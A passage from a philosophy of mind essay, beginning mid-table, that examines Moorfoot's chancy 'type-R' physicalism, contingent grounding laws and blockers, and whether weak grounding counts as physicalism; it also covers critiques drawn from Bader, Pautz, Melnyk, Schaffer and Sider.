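|---|---|---|---|
| Is Ann's pain fundamental? | No | No | Yes |
| Could her brain state occur without pain? | No | Yes, under other laws | Yes, under other laws |
| Could the same kind of pain exist with nothing to ground it? | No, according to Bader | No, according to Bader | Yes |

Substance dualism, the view that mind and body are separate things, shows that the distinction is not just verbal. According to Bader, one thing's properties cannot ground those of a wholly separate thing, so the substance dualist has to say that the brain causes changes in the soul. A property dualist who appeals to causation uses the same mechanism within a single subject.

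In Kripke's story, the dualist's God still has to add pains after making the physical world. If the laws are contingent grounding laws, God has to settle which laws hold, and the pains then follow without being a further fundamental item. A critic might answer that choosing a law that turns C-fibre stimulation into pain is already an extra step beyond making the physical world. She could add J. J. C. Smart's objection, which Bader considers an important challenge, that such laws apply only to highly complex physical states and so look unlike the other laws of physics.

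Bader describes a property dualist who agrees with the physicalist that brain states ground pains according to contingent laws, but denies that a property must be physical if a physical property grounds it in this way. The two would agree about which worlds are possible and about why Ann is in pain, and disagree only about whether her pain is physical.

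## Weak grounding as a matter of chance

Blockers and contingent grounding laws both allow a world where Ann's brain is just as it is here and she feels nothing, but only if something else about that world is different. Moorfoot thinks that world and ours could have the same physical facts and the same laws, with no blocker in either, because Ann's brain state had only a certain chance of grounding her pain.

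Moorfoot uses "type-R physicalism" for any form of physicalism on which zombies are possible. The R presumably stands for "reconciliatory", Moorfoot's name for the reply that the possibility of zombies does not threaten physicalism. A type-R physicalist accepts the first two premises of Chalmers's argument and rejects the third. Physicalists who believe in contingent grounding laws therefore count as type-R. Moorfoot defends a version called stochastic ground physicalism, on which every fact either is a basic physical fact or is fully grounded in basic physical facts, but some of these grounds have only a chance of producing what they ground.

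### The model

Suppose that Socrates is looking at some flowers. Let P now stand for his physical profile as he does so, and not for the whole physical truth about the world. Let M be the fact that he has the experience that goes with seeing them. Moorfoot pairs P with a set Ω of the outcomes that are possible given P. If P strongly grounds M, the set has one member:

Ω = {M}

If the grounding is chancy, there are at least two, and each has a chance greater than 0 and less than 1:

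Ω = {M, not-M}

The chance of M is the chance that P grounds M. If M obtains, P fully grounds it; otherwise, Socrates is a zombie with the same physical profile. Ω could also include other experiences, such as seeing the red petals the way we see green ones.

A chancy full ground differs from a partial ground. Suppose a visual experience M requires activity in two areas of the brain. Activity in one area alone has no chance of grounding M, so it is only a partial ground. Activity in both areas has a chance of grounding M, so it is a full ground with no part missing, even if M does not result.

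Although P does not guarantee M, Moorfoot holds that the connection between them is still necessary in one respect. P gives M the same chance in every possible world. If the chance is 0.99, then

□(P → the chance of M is 0.99)

This replaces □(P → M), which is false on this view.

Even if physics were completely deterministic, so that the past fixed every movement of every particle in Socrates' brain, it would still be a matter of chance whether he had an experience. Eva (2022), in *Chancy Covariance and the Mind Body Problem*, proposes that mind depends on matter in a way that combines determinism about the physical world with indeterminism about the mental one. On this view, mental states depend necessarily on simultaneous physical states, but the dependence is chancy.

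Others had suggested similar ideas before. Moorfoot credits one to Barbara Gail Montero, who wrote in *Must Physicalism Imply the Supervenience of the Mental on the Physical?* (2013) that a person's physical makeup might leave it to chance what her experience is like. Craver, in *Stochastic supervenience*, considered a chancy connection between the physical facts and all the others, by analogy with the apparent failure of determinism in parts of physics. Craver was mainly interested in how mechanisms explain things, not in zombies.

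### One chance for each person

Socrates' physical profile changes when he turns from the flowers to listen to a lyre. If each new profile had its own independent 0.99 chance of grounding an experience, the chance that a thousand of them would all do so would be about 1 in 23,000. Moorfoot rules this out by assuming that the chances belong to persons, so Socrates either is a zombie or isn't, and does not switch between the two.

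We can't check Moorfoot's assumption by introspection, because we could not have noticed any blanks in our experience. Someone who felt nothing for five minutes would form the same physical memory traces as usual, so when her experience returned, she would presumably seem to remember an unbroken afternoon.

If Socrates' physical profile at noon gives him only a chance of experience, and so does his profile at one o'clock, the physicalist also needs to explain why the two outcomes always match. If he is conscious at one o'clock partly *because* he was conscious at noon, then his later experience depends on an earlier experience as well as on his physical state. The physicalist might do better to treat the physical profile of his whole life as the ground, with a single chance for all of it.

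### A hundred people

Moorfoot does not offer specific chances. The two outcomes might be equally likely, or zombies might be very rare. As an illustration, suppose that each person has a 0.99 chance of being conscious, and that one person's outcome makes no difference to anyone else's. The chance that all of 100 people are conscious is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is probably at least one zombie among them. In a population of eight billion we should expect about 80 million. For there to be an even chance of no zombies at all in a population of that size, each person's chance of being one would have to be about 1 in 11.5 billion.

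On the chancy view, Ann could be in pain while her physical duplicate next door is a zombie, so even weak supervenience fails. Contingent grounding laws rule this out, because a law that links a brain state with pain applies to everyone in the same world. Allowing such a mixed world is an advantage for anyone who trusts conceivability, since it seems as conceivable as a world consisting only of zombies. But the chancy view makes it harder to know about other minds.

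Because other people resemble us, we usually assume that they feel pain. If strong grounding is true and Ann's brain state grounds her pain, then anyone in that state is in pain too. If the grounding is chancy, being in that state makes pain only probable, and we could learn nothing more from a brain scan or a conversation, since a zombie would have the same brain state and say the same things as someone in pain.

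This would not be very troubling if we knew that the chance was 0.99, since we are less sure than that of many things we claim to know. But we have no way of finding out what the chance is. Physicists estimate the chance that an atom will decay by observing many atoms, but each of us can observe consciousness in only one person. And because the chance applies to each person rather than each experience, a lifetime of experiences counts as a single trial. If you start by treating every possible value of the chance as equally likely, and then count your own consciousness as one success, the probability that the next person is conscious is 2/3. Even this may be too high, because no one could have discovered that they were a zombie.

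A physicalist might reply that we should prefer a simple theory, and that a chance close to 1 is simpler than a chance of, say, 0.73. But a chance of exactly 1 is simpler still, and if P gives M that chance in every world, P guarantees M.

### What the view offers

Moorfoot recommends type-R physicalism as a combination of three claims that no other physicalist can accept together. The first is a rich ("thick") conception of consciousness, on which an experience is more than a state with a certain causal role. The second is Goff's claim that our concepts of experiences are transparent, and so reveal what experiences essentially are. The third is modal rationalism, the claim that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible. Moorfoot does not argue that every physicalist should want all three.

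Type-A physicalists traditionally reject the rich conception. The chancy view seems to require a richer conception, because if experiencing red were a matter of functional organization, a brain with that organization would be guaranteed to experience red.

Type-C physicalists expect that we will eventually be able to deduce experiences from physical facts. Moorfoot argues that they must therefore say some of our present concepts, physical or phenomenal, do not reveal the natures of the things they pick out. Type-R physicalists explain differently why Mary, the color scientist in the black-and-white room, can't deduce what red looks like. They say she may grasp the physical facts perfectly, but those facts do not entail what it is like to see red.

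Type-B physicalists say that zombies are conceivable but impossible, so they have to give up modal rationalism. Type-R physicalists can keep it, because on their view a world where P holds without M is both conceivable and possible.

| Type | Rich conception of consciousness | Transparent concepts | Conceivability implies possibility | Premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Can accept | Can accept | Zombies are conceivable |
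| B | Can accept | Can accept | No | If conceivable, they are possible |
| C | Can accept | No | Can accept | Zombies are conceivable |
| R | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they are possible, physicalism is false |

Rabin argues that modal rationalism makes every truth about a world deducible from a description of its fundamental level, which would rule out chancy grounding. Moorfoot replies that the argument assumes Entailment, which Rabin regards as nearly part of the meaning of "fundamental". Believers in weak grounding already reject that assumption, so the objection gives them no new reason to worry.

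The combination will appeal most to someone who finds the first two premises of the zombie argument convincing but also thinks, because of the causal argument, that experiences must be physical. She may not need chance, though, since someone who believes in contingent grounding laws can accept the same three claims. The chancy view's only advantage is that it allows mixed worlds, which are hard to reconcile with contingent laws.

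### Whether a chancy ground explains

Physicalists appeal to grounding because they want physical facts to explain experience. Kit Fine holds that this sort of explanation requires a metaphysically necessary connection between what explains and what is explained. Rosen goes further and writes that for grounding "the very idea of a probabilistic connection makes no sense". If they are right, P does not explain M even when M obtains. Moorfoot considers several ways to answer them.

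One option is to separate grounding from explanation. Perhaps grounding is a relation in the world that need not meet the standards we set for explanations. P would then fully ground M without fully explaining it, and nothing else would fully explain it either. A physicalist could say that every fact about experience needs a full ground but not a full explanation. Only separatists, who distinguish grounding from the explanations it supports, can take this option. It also gives up much of what made grounding more attractive than bare supervenience.

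Another answer is to allow explanations that do not necessitate what they explain, as we do with causes. In Feynman's example, the radioactive material explains why the Geiger counter set off the bomb, although the bomb might not have gone off even with the material there. Perhaps a law of metaphysics links P with M in a similar way. The comparison with causation at least shows that an explanation is not refuted just because what it explains might not have happened, though Rosen would say that grounding differs from causation on this point.

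### Opposing grounds

Moorfoot also suggests that it matters where the chance comes in. Some philosophers who think free will requires indeterminism face a similar problem, since an action that happens by chance seems not to be under the agent's control. They respond by asking where chance could enter the process leading to the action without undermining control.

In *The fundamental and the brute*, Bader allows grounding to involve a chancy step of this kind. Elsewhere he treats metaphysical grounding as necessitating, but here he makes an exception for grounds that compete. Suppose that a person, A, divides like an amoeba into two people, B and C, who have equally good claims to be A. There is a ground for saying that A is B and another for saying that A is C. The grounds can't both succeed, because B and C are different people, and they can't both fail, because only the success of one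 could stop the other. So one of them succeeds, and which one is a matter of chance. Since they are evenly balanced, each has a chance of 1/2.

Bader calls a ground with a rival *incomplete*. We make such a ground complete by taking the rival away, whereas a partial ground becomes full when we add what is missing. If C had died in the process, the ground for saying that A is B would have guaranteed that A is B.

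Bader's model doesn't fit zombies, as Moorfoot points out, because it requires at least two competing grounds and here there is only P. Something in Socrates' brain is a ground for his having an experience, but nothing seems to be a ground for his having none. On Bader's account, a ground without a competitor guarantees its result, so zombies would be impossible. A physicalist could suppose that some other feature of the brain favors the absence of experience, but her only reason to believe in it would be that it makes zombies possible.

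One part of Bader's account might still help her. He says that a chancy ground explains its result incompletely, and that the explanation is stronger the less it leaves to chance. P would explain almost completely why Socrates has an experience if his chance of having one was 0.99, but much less if it was 0.5. This seems more accurate than Moorfoot's claim that a chancy ground can explain its result fully. But it means that how well physicalism explains consciousness depends on a probability we can't discover.

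### An essence that points only downward

Moorfoot's other proposals keep the idea that explanations come from the essences of things. One is that essences may be contingent. Allan Gibbard argued that a statue can be contingently identical with a lump of clay, and if identity can be contingent, perhaps essence can be too. Most philosophers think identity is never contingent, so this argument is unlikely to persuade many of them.

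The more promising proposal uses Fine's claim that a grounded fact "points" to its grounds, not the other way around. A believer in strong grounding also has to explain why the grounded fact always obtains when its ground does, but if the grounding is chancy, there is no such regularity to explain.

So Moorfoot needs only the claim that pain must have a physical ground. Whenever Ann is in pain, she is in pain because of her brain state, and the nature of pain explains why it has a physical ground. If she had the same brain state but felt nothing, there would be no pain whose nature needed explaining.

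This removes the hardest thing that a believer in strong grounding has to explain, but part of the problem remains. Moorfoot says we need not explain why a brain state comes with an experience of red and not green, as long as both are among its possible outcomes. Something has to explain why each physical state has the possible outcomes it does. Presumably, nothing that happens in a stone has any chance of grounding pain, and hitting your thumb has no chance of grounding the taste of coffee. The claim that pain has some physical ground or other does not explain these limits. In Bader's account, the competing grounds explain the range of outcomes. With only one ground, Moorfoot needs another explanation, and the gap that Zach Blaesi described on the Blog of the APA seems to reappear between brain states and their sets of possible experiences.

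### Why there is an experience and not its absence

Suppose that Socrates is conscious, so that P grounds M. Moorfoot accepts that nothing fully grounds the fact that M obtained *instead of* not-M, because P was equally compatible with both outcomes and which one occurred was a matter of chance. Bader says the same about competing grounds. The only thing left unexplained is why one outcome occurred rather than the other.

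A critic may object that when there are only two possible outcomes, asking why Socrates is conscious seems to be the same as asking why he is conscious and not a zombie. If P doesn't answer the second question, she will say, it doesn't answer the first either. The best reply is that we already distinguish such questions about causes. We can explain why the bomb went off by citing the radioactive material, even if nothing explains why the counter registered that reading when it might not have. Philosophers like deRosset think a complete explanation leaves no possible exceptions, so they will not accept that this one is complete. The dispute then returns to whether they are right about what a complete explanation requires.

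The contrastive fact also causes trouble for the definition of the view, on which *every* fact is physical or has a physical ground. Moorfoot replies that facts about what grounds what may not need grounds, and that a physicalist needs grounds only for ordinary facts such as M. But Moorfoot also assumes, for simplicity, that P does not ground absences. So if Socrates were a zombie, his lack of experience would have no ground in P, and it seems to be an ordinary fact about him. If the chance of M is anything like 0.99, there are probably zombies in our own world, so the physicalist cannot dismiss this as a problem only for other worlds. She would need to say that absences have some other physical ground, or that they don't need grounds.

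### Ghosts

Moorfoot takes from Goff the problem of whether there could be experience without brains if there could be brains without experience, and does not claim to have solved it. A subject whose experiences have no physical ground is called a ghost.

The claims that make this view attractive also make ghosts a particular difficulty for it. Moorfoot's explanation of grounding requires that pain by its nature have a physical ground, so ghosts in pain would be impossible. If conceivability implies possibility, they must also be inconceivable. And if our concept of pain is transparent, careful reflection on what pain is like should reveal that it needs a physical ground. Moorfoot imagines a second Mary, who knows all the phenomenal facts and no physical ones. If Moorfoot's explanation is right, it seems that she should be able to work out that she has a body, but it is hard to see how.

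Moorfoot mentions some ways in which experience might reveal its physical basis. Greg Janzen argues that experience always involves a perspective, and that having a perspective requires a body. Katalin Farkas argues that phenomenal properties are inseparable from their causal powers. The way colors resemble one another may also reveal something about the structure of what underlies them. None of these clearly shows that the basis of experience is physical. A ghost could perhaps have a perspective and causal powers, and something nonphysical could have the same structure as the brain's responses to color.

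Aleksiev raises the related question of whether experiences reveal the *essences* of their grounds. Moorfoot thinks they need to reveal only that they have a physical ground, not what that ground is. The second Mary does not seem to meet even this more modest requirement. If necessary, Moorfoot would settle for translucent concepts, which reveal only part of the nature of an experience. The need for a physical ground could then belong to the hidden part, but a type-B physicalist can say much the same about whatever rules out zombies.

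The physicalist could instead stop relying on the nature of pain, let chancy laws connect brain states with experiences, and accept that ghosts are possible but deny that any exist in our world. She would have to answer Bader's objection that a property cannot be fundamental in one world and grounded in another. She can't easily reply that the ghost has some property other than pain, because if our concept of pain is transparent, whatever feels exactly like Ann's pain is pain.

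## Whether weak grounding still counts as physicalism

A philosopher who appeals to blockers, contingent grounding laws or chancy grounding can say that physical facts fully ground experience and that zombies are still possible. Many physicalists would answer that anyone who accepts the possibility of zombies is a dualist. Daniel Stoljar argues more generally, in a passage that Moorfoot quotes, that physicalism has to differ from the standard versions of dualism and so must imply, at least roughly, that physical properties metaphysically necessitate all the others.

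Without necessitation, it can be hard to see what a physicalist says about Ann's pain that a dualist denies. But Stoljar's premise is only that the two views must differ somehow. His conclusion that physicalism requires necessitation follows only if they must differ about what is possible, and believers in weak grounding think they differ about what is fundamental. Whether Leuenberger meets the necessitation condition depends on how loosely we read it, because he holds that no physical property necessitates Ann's experience of red, but that the physical facts together with "and that is all" do.

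Moorfoot sets out four ways to reply. A physicalist might conclude that the old distinctions between physicalism, emergentism and dualism have broken down, and stop asking where her theory belongs. She might keep the distinctions but redraw them so that some borderline theories, such as Russellian monism, count as physicalist. She might replace necessitation with another condition, for instance that every fact must have a physical ground. Or she might treat physicalism as a cluster concept, which has typical features but no condition that every physicalist theory must satisfy.

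Giving up or redrawing the distinctions comes close to conceding the charge. Galen Strawson, for example, uses "realistic physicalism" for a form of panpsychism on which experience belongs to the basic constituents of matter, and few physicalists would recognize that view as theirs. Replacing necessitation with grounding requires the principle that any fact fully grounded by a physical fact is also physical, which Moorfoot calls Physicality. A critic can object that this holds only when the physical fact guarantees the fact it grounds. Moorfoot argues against this objection from the marks of physicalism instead of simply assuming it is wrong.

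### The marks of physicalism

The marks come from Schaffer, who proposed them as the core intuitions behind physicalism. Moorfoot divides them into six.

- **Supervenience base:** everything else supervenes on the physical.
- **Metaphysical connection:** the levels of reality, such as the neural and the mental, have a metaphysical link between them.
- **Ultimate grounding:** physical facts ultimately ground everything.
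- **Explanation:** the physical explains everything else.
- **Equal footing:** experience is not a special case.
- **Free lunch:** once God has fixed the physical facts, He has nothing further to do.

Moorfoot argues that chancy grounding does very well by these standards. Suppose again that Socrates' physical profile P gives his experience M a chance of 0.99. M does not supervene on P, but the chance of M does, because P gives M the same chance in every possible world. Moorfoot sees no reason for physicalism to require more, provided that nothing nonphysical determines the chances. If God tossed a nonphysical die to decide whether each body would be conscious, physicalism would be false. But it is hard to say what physical fact could determine the chances. One candidate is how often a physical property occurs with an experience across possible worlds, but that frequency is as much a fact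 about experience as about physics.

Metaphysical connection is easier to secure, since any experience that occurs has a ground. Ultimate grounding is also easier to secure if we set aside the fact that M occurred instead of not-M, which has no full ground. Whether weak grounding provides explanation depends on whether a ground that leaves its result to chance can fully explain that result. A physicalist who answers Fine and Rosen by separating grounding from explanation can no longer claim this mark.

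Equal footing is harder to establish. It would be absurd for a proof to be sound a third of the time and unsound the rest while every physical fact stayed the same. If only experience can have a chancy ground, then experience is a special case. Moorfoot replies with examples from other areas. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that the physical facts don't settle whether someone means addition or "quaddition", a rule of the kind Kripke made famous, which matches addition in every sum the person has done. Ross Cameron argues that it is contingent whether things compose anything. In a case due to John Norton, a particle rests on top of a specially shaped dome, and Newton's laws allow it to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment. The parts of the system therefore do not fix what the system does.

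These examples give limited support. Norton's particle moves in one case and not in the other, so the two cases differ physically, whereas Socrates and his zombie twin do not. The claims about meaning and composition are highly controversial, and someone who rejects them will still think experience is the exception. Moorfoot also acknowledges that nobody thinks a composite object could exist without parts, while many people think they can conceive of a ghost.

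To assess whether consciousness is a free lunch, Moorfoot distinguishes a story that has no gaps from one that reaches its ending. If grounding is weak, God need not add anything nonphysical to Socrates' body for Socrates to be conscious, so the story reaches its ending. But God could not ensure that Socrates was conscious by arranging the physical facts. Physicalists usually mean that the physical facts settle everything else, and in that sense consciousness is not a free lunch.

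Moorfoot defends only the chancy view. The other forms of weak grounding do better on some marks and worse on others.

| Mark | Blockers | Contingent grounding laws | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervenience base | Yes, if nothing is added to the physical facts | Only among worlds with the same grounding laws | Only for the chances of experiences |
| Metaphysical connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ultimate grounding | Yes | Yes, unless the laws themselves need grounds | Yes, except for contrastive facts |
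| Explanation | If a full explanation can have exceptions | If a full explanation can have exceptions | If a full explanation can have exceptions |
| Equal footing | Partly, if a fifth force could stop a glass from being fragile | No, if other grounding laws are necessary | Doubtful |
| Free lunch | Yes | No, if God has to choose the laws | God has nothing to add, but the result is not settled |

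The charge of dualism is therefore weakest against Leuenberger, on whose view God would not have to add anything to the physical facts to produce experience. It is strongest against accounts that rely on contingent laws, because dualists also accept that experience supervenes on the physical among worlds with the same laws.

Counting the marks may also make weak grounding look better than it is. Metaphysical connection, ultimate grounding and explanation all follow more or less directly from the claim that the physical facts *ground* experience, so a dualist could acquire them by replacing "cause" with "ground" in her account of brains and pains. Weak grounding has trouble with the remaining marks, supervenience, equal footing and the free lunch, which do not depend on this choice of word.

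### Emergentism

Emergentists hold that sufficiently complex physical systems have genuinely new properties. In the 1920s, C. D. Broad defended a version in which basic laws link these new properties to the physical ones. The chancy view may look like emergentism because it also treats a fact about experience as basic, namely that Socrates is conscious instead of a zombie.

Moorfoot replies that the two views treat different things as basic. Emergentists hold that experience itself is new relative to the physical facts, whereas Moorfoot holds that the physical facts account for the experience and only a contrastive fact is basic. Moorfoot adds that if the source of the chances is physical, the physical facts even give us reason to expect contrastive facts of this kind. This seems too strong. Mary, who knew all of physics before she saw red, would have had no reason to expect a basic fact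 about the experience of red unless she also knew that certain brain states had a chance of grounding that experience. Emergentists say that physics leaves out this fact about chances.

Moorfoot's main contrast, between an experience that has a full physical ground and one that does not, is real, but it is only as clear as the notion of a full ground. Physicalists who believe in strong grounding face this difficulty too.

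### Whether strong grounding is any safer

Zach Blesi admits on the Blog of the APA that it is far from clear whether physicalists need the notion of grounding to state their minimal commitments. Jessica Wilson thinks they would do better without it. "Brain states ground pains" could be true because a pain is a functional state that a brain state realizes, or because pain is related to the brain state as red is to scarlet. These are different accounts of what pain is and what it can cause. A physicalist who makes only the grounding claim has not said which account is right, and specifying the relation seems to make the grounding claim unnecessary.

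Wilson also points out that the formal features of grounding do not exclude antiphysicalist relations, as Pautz (2020) reports in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*. An emergentist could say that brain states "Schmound" experiences, where Schmounding has the same logical properties as grounding but produces something over and above the brain. If the two relations differ, they must differ in something other than their logical properties.

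Pautz considers an answer based on a proposal of Rosen's. Roughly, one fact is nothing over and above another if the second grounds the first and, in every possible world where the first holds, something more basic grounds it. So pain is nothing over and above the brain if brain states ground it in our world and it has a ground in every world where it occurs. This definition doesn't require grounds to necessitate what they ground, so weak grounding can satisfy it even if zombies are possible, provided that ghosts, which have experiences without any ground, are not. Pautz finds it quite plausible that there are worlds where experiences have no ground, and suggests that physicalists might reject the "nothing over and above" requirement instead.

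Melnyk (2015), in *Grounding And The Formulation Of Physicalism*, argues that necessitation does not help with this problem. He asks us to compare three cases:

1. By a basic law of nature, a neural state guarantees that a pain will follow a moment later.
2. By a basic law of nature, the neural state guarantees that the pain occurs at the same moment.
3. The neural state guarantees, with metaphysical necessity and for no further reason, that the pain occurs at the same moment.

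When the pain comes later than the neural state, it is clearly something over and above that state. Melnyk thinks that supposing this changes when the interval shrinks to nothing would "attribute magical powers to time". He also sees no reason why it should change when the necessity becomes metaphysical. Someone who accepts Hume's dictum, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, will object to the last step. But a physicalist who relies on basic grounding laws can hardly make this objection, since her own laws are unexplained necessary connections between properties she takes to be distinct.

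If Melnyk is right, whatever makes pain nothing over and above the brain must be a feature of grounding other than necessitation. Weak grounding has that feature too, if it exists. So a defender of strong grounding can't dismiss weak grounding merely because it lacks necessitation. Physicalism may still require necessitation, since a condition can be required without being sufficient.

Many who believe in grounding say that it is primitive, meaning that we cannot define it in other terms. Melnyk objects that we could not then tell from its nature that a grounded thing is nothing over and above its ground. Physicalists cannot make this true by stipulation either. Only things with heights can stand in the relation *taller than*, because the relation consists in facts about heights. A primitive relation does not consist in any such facts, so Melnyk thinks that nothing could stop it from linking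 a physical state with something plainly nonphysical. This last claim goes too far, because identity is plausibly primitive, yet it cannot hold between a man and a number. Still, it is fair to ask for a reason to believe that a grounded thing is nothing over and above its ground.

Melnyk prefers realization. Suppose being in pain just is being in some state that meets a certain condition, such as playing a particular causal role. If a neural state meets that condition because of the laws of physics and the physical circumstances, it realizes the pain. The pain is then nothing extra, because being in pain consists only in being in a state that meets the condition. However, the account depends on this view of pain, which many nonreductive physicalists reject and Moorfoot's rich conception of consciousness excludes. The account also rules out zombies, since a physical duplicate in the same circumstances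 and under the same physical laws would also have a state that meets the condition.

### As many laws as a dualist

Physicalists often argue that their view is simpler than dualism, because a dualist needs basic laws linking brains with experiences in addition to the laws of physics. Chalmers has remarked that physicists hope for basic laws simple enough to write on the front of a T-shirt, and that we should expect the same of a theory of consciousness. Robert Adams doubted that this was possible, because writing all the links in one compact formula would require a single ordering of every quality we experience. He thought the taste of anise, for example, clearly does not come between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulfide.

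Pautz argues that a physicalist who relies on grounding and denies identity has a T-shirt problem too. Even in the best case, she needs laws such as this:

- If the neurons in a certain area of someone's brain fire at overall rate R, this *grounds* her feeling pain of intensity f(R), where f is a simple mathematical function.

A dualist needs the same law, with "causes, by a law of nature" in place of "grounds". Both views would need further laws for smells, colors and so on. Pautz suggests calling one relation "zinging" and the other "blinging", which makes the dispute between Schaffer and Chalmers look much less profound. Schaffer also says that the grounding laws hold in every metaphysically possible world. But he explains this by saying that the metaphysically possible worlds are those that share our grounding laws. Pautz thinks we treat these laws as more important than the dualist's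 partly by convention.

Pautz supports the comparison with an example from physics. Suppose three contingent laws determine how the universe changes over time. An eccentric philosopher proposes instead that the first state of the universe grounds every later state, according to three necessary laws. Her theory is no simpler, since she still needs three laws. Pautz concludes that making the links between brains and experiences necessary doesn't simplify anything either. He adds that it wouldn't help to say they follow from the essence of experience or that we could know them a priori.

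An identity physicalist has no such laws, because on her view an increase in pain is just an increase in firing. Pautz thinks that only this kind of physicalism has the simplicity that makes physicalism attractive, but he can't accept it. One of his reasons is that colors have a feature that neural patterns lack. Anything almost exactly like a color is itself a color, so no series of tiny changes could turn a color into a sound. But a series of tiny changes could turn the neural pattern for red into the neural pattern for a sound.

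One of Schaffer's replies is that only fundamental things count against a theory's simplicity, so a dualist's fundamental experiences count against it but grounded experiences don't. Pautz imagines a philosopher who thinks that hallucinating a tomato involves a red, round, nonphysical object distinct from anything in the brain. It seems implausible that this object would make her theory more complex if the brain caused it but not if the brain grounded it.

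Schaffer (2020) gives a more specific reply in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, comparing the links between brains and experiences with the fundamental laws of physics. Those laws concern simple properties, apply to the whole universe and describe how it changes over time. A law about C-fibres and pain would concern a complicated property of a medium-sized organism at a single moment. Such a link would be very odd as a fundamental law, but it is what we should expect of grounding. For example, an organism's chemical properties make it alive at a given moment.

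Pautz answers that the links for experience would be unusual even among grounding laws. He suggests that a few very general principles could cover mountains, holes and everything else without experiences, but that brains would need a long list of their own. Schaffer concedes that ground physicalism has a "daunting" T-shirt problem, and that reductive physicalism may have the advantage here. The argument about fundamental laws still seems to favor grounding over dualism somewhat. It has no premise about necessity, so believers in weak grounding can use it too.

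Chancy grounding may make it harder for physicalists to say that experiences cause behavior. Suppose you see a red light and brake. On a common account, your experience caused you to brake if you would not have braked without it. Pautz allows that the experience meets this condition if grounding is strong. If we hold the grounding law fixed, then in the nearest world where you don't have the experience, you also lack the brain state that grounds it, so you don't brake. (He adds that a dualist could define a very similar relation by holding her own laws fixed, and that we could not tell the two relations apart by introspection.) If the grounding laws are contingent, the physicalist could also hold them fixed. But if grounding is chancy, the nearest world without the experience seems to be one where your brain is exactly the same and the chance turned out differently, and there you would brake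 anyway.

In reply to a similar worry, Moorfoot says that physicalists who accept necessitation also have to explain what experiences do when brain states are enough to produce our movements. Moorfoot adds that the usual explanations, such as that an experience inherits some of the causal powers of its ground, do not require necessitation. This is true, but Moorfoot seems unable to use the account on which whether one event causes another depends on what would have happened without the first.

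### What grounds the grounding facts

As Ted Sider observes in *Ground grounded*, grounding appealed to philosophers who wanted a metaphysical link between levels without having to define it as necessitation. But Sider also raised a problem about such links. He holds that fundamental facts should involve only fundamental things, a principle he calls purity. Cities are not fundamental, so the fact that New York is a city must hold because of facts about particles or fields. The fact that those facts *ground* New York's being a city is also about a city, so by purity it can't be fundamental either, and something must ground it. Likewise, if B is a fact about Ann's brain and Q is the fact that she is in pain, something must ground the fact that B grounds Q.

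Bennett and deRosset answer that B itself does. Dasgupta answers that B does so together with a fact about what pain is, such as that it is part of pain's nature that anyone in Ann's brain state is in pain. He says that the fact about pain's nature is autonomous, meaning that it makes no sense to ask what grounds it. So he thinks physicalism should require grounds only for the other, substantive facts. *On the Intelligibility of Grounding Autonomy*, a Virginia Tech thesis, describes this as an attempt to sidestep Sider's challenge.

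This answer is more attractive for cities and parties than for pain, whose nature does not seem to mention brains at all.

Melnyk also worries about the grounding relation itself. In 2003, Michael Lynch and Joshua Glasgow argued that if physicalists use some relation to connect everything with the physical, instances of that relation must be physically acceptable too. A complete physics would not mention grounding. If physical facts ground each instance of grounding, that creates another instance that needs a ground, and so on without end. Melnyk thinks realization avoids the problem, because for one state to realize another is just for certain conditions to hold, all of which a physicalist already accepts.

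Weak grounding makes Sider's problem harder in some forms and not in others:

- **Contingent laws.** Dasgupta's answer is no longer available, since the natures of things are necessary and these laws are not. It also makes sense to ask why we have these laws and not others, so they don't seem to be autonomous. B alone could ground the fact that it grounds Q only weakly, because there are worlds where B holds and this fact does not, and presumably this would require another contingent law. If the physicalist says instead that the law is fundamental, she violates purity by having a fundamental law about pain, just as a dualist does.
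- **Chance.** Since B gives Q the same chance in every world, the fact that it does so could follow from the nature of pain, as Dasgupta would want. What remains is the fact that B succeeded in grounding Q on this occasion. B might have a chance of grounding that fact too, with one chance outcome settling both. This adds nothing basic beyond the contrastive fact that Moorfoot already accepts.
- **Blockers.** Leuenberger does not think that grounding claims state facts, so for him there is nothing to ground. If they do state facts, then B grounds Q only where there is no chromaplasm, and it is natural to include this absence in whatever grounds the fact that B grounds Q.

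So contingent laws have the most serious difficulty.

### Grounds that are only partly physical

Even if every grounding fact has a ground, physicalism may still be false. Modest grounding antiphysicalism is the view that every fact about experience has a full ground, but that only part of this ground need be physical. For example, Ann's pain might be fully grounded in her brain state together with a fundamental law about brains and pains. Or the ground might include simple, nonphysical properties of the particles in her brain, which give rise to pain when the particles are arranged in the right way.

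On this view, pain is not fundamental, and its full ground may even necessitate it, as it does if the ground includes an exceptionless law. But the view is not physicalist, because something nonphysical helps to account for Ann's pain. Zombies are also possible on this view, because Ann's brain state is only a partial ground and can occur without the rest. So being grounded, even strongly, is not enough to make pain physically acceptable. The whole ground has to be physical, as Moorfoot's Physicality principle requires.

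It therefore matters what belongs in the ground. An antiphysicalist may include the law about brains and pains, while a physicalist may say that the brain state is the full ground and that a contingent law merely connects it with the pain. They agree about which worlds are possible, that Ann's pain is not fundamental, and that it would not have occurred under other laws. The physicalist can appeal to Schaffer's comparison with Lewis Carroll's puzzle, in which a rule of inference leads from premises to a conclusion without being a premise itself. But even if the law is not a ground, it is part of what our world is like. It concerns pain, it could have been otherwise, and nothing physical seems to account for it. If the law is a fact, it is neither a basic physical fact nor one that physical facts ground, so the physicalist's view does not meet the usual definition of grounding physicalism.

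Physicalists who accept blockers have less to worry about. If a critic insists on adding something to their ground for Ann's pain, the addition will be the fact that nothing interferes. The absence of chromaplasm is not a nonphysical ingredient of her pain in the way that a basic law about pain would be.
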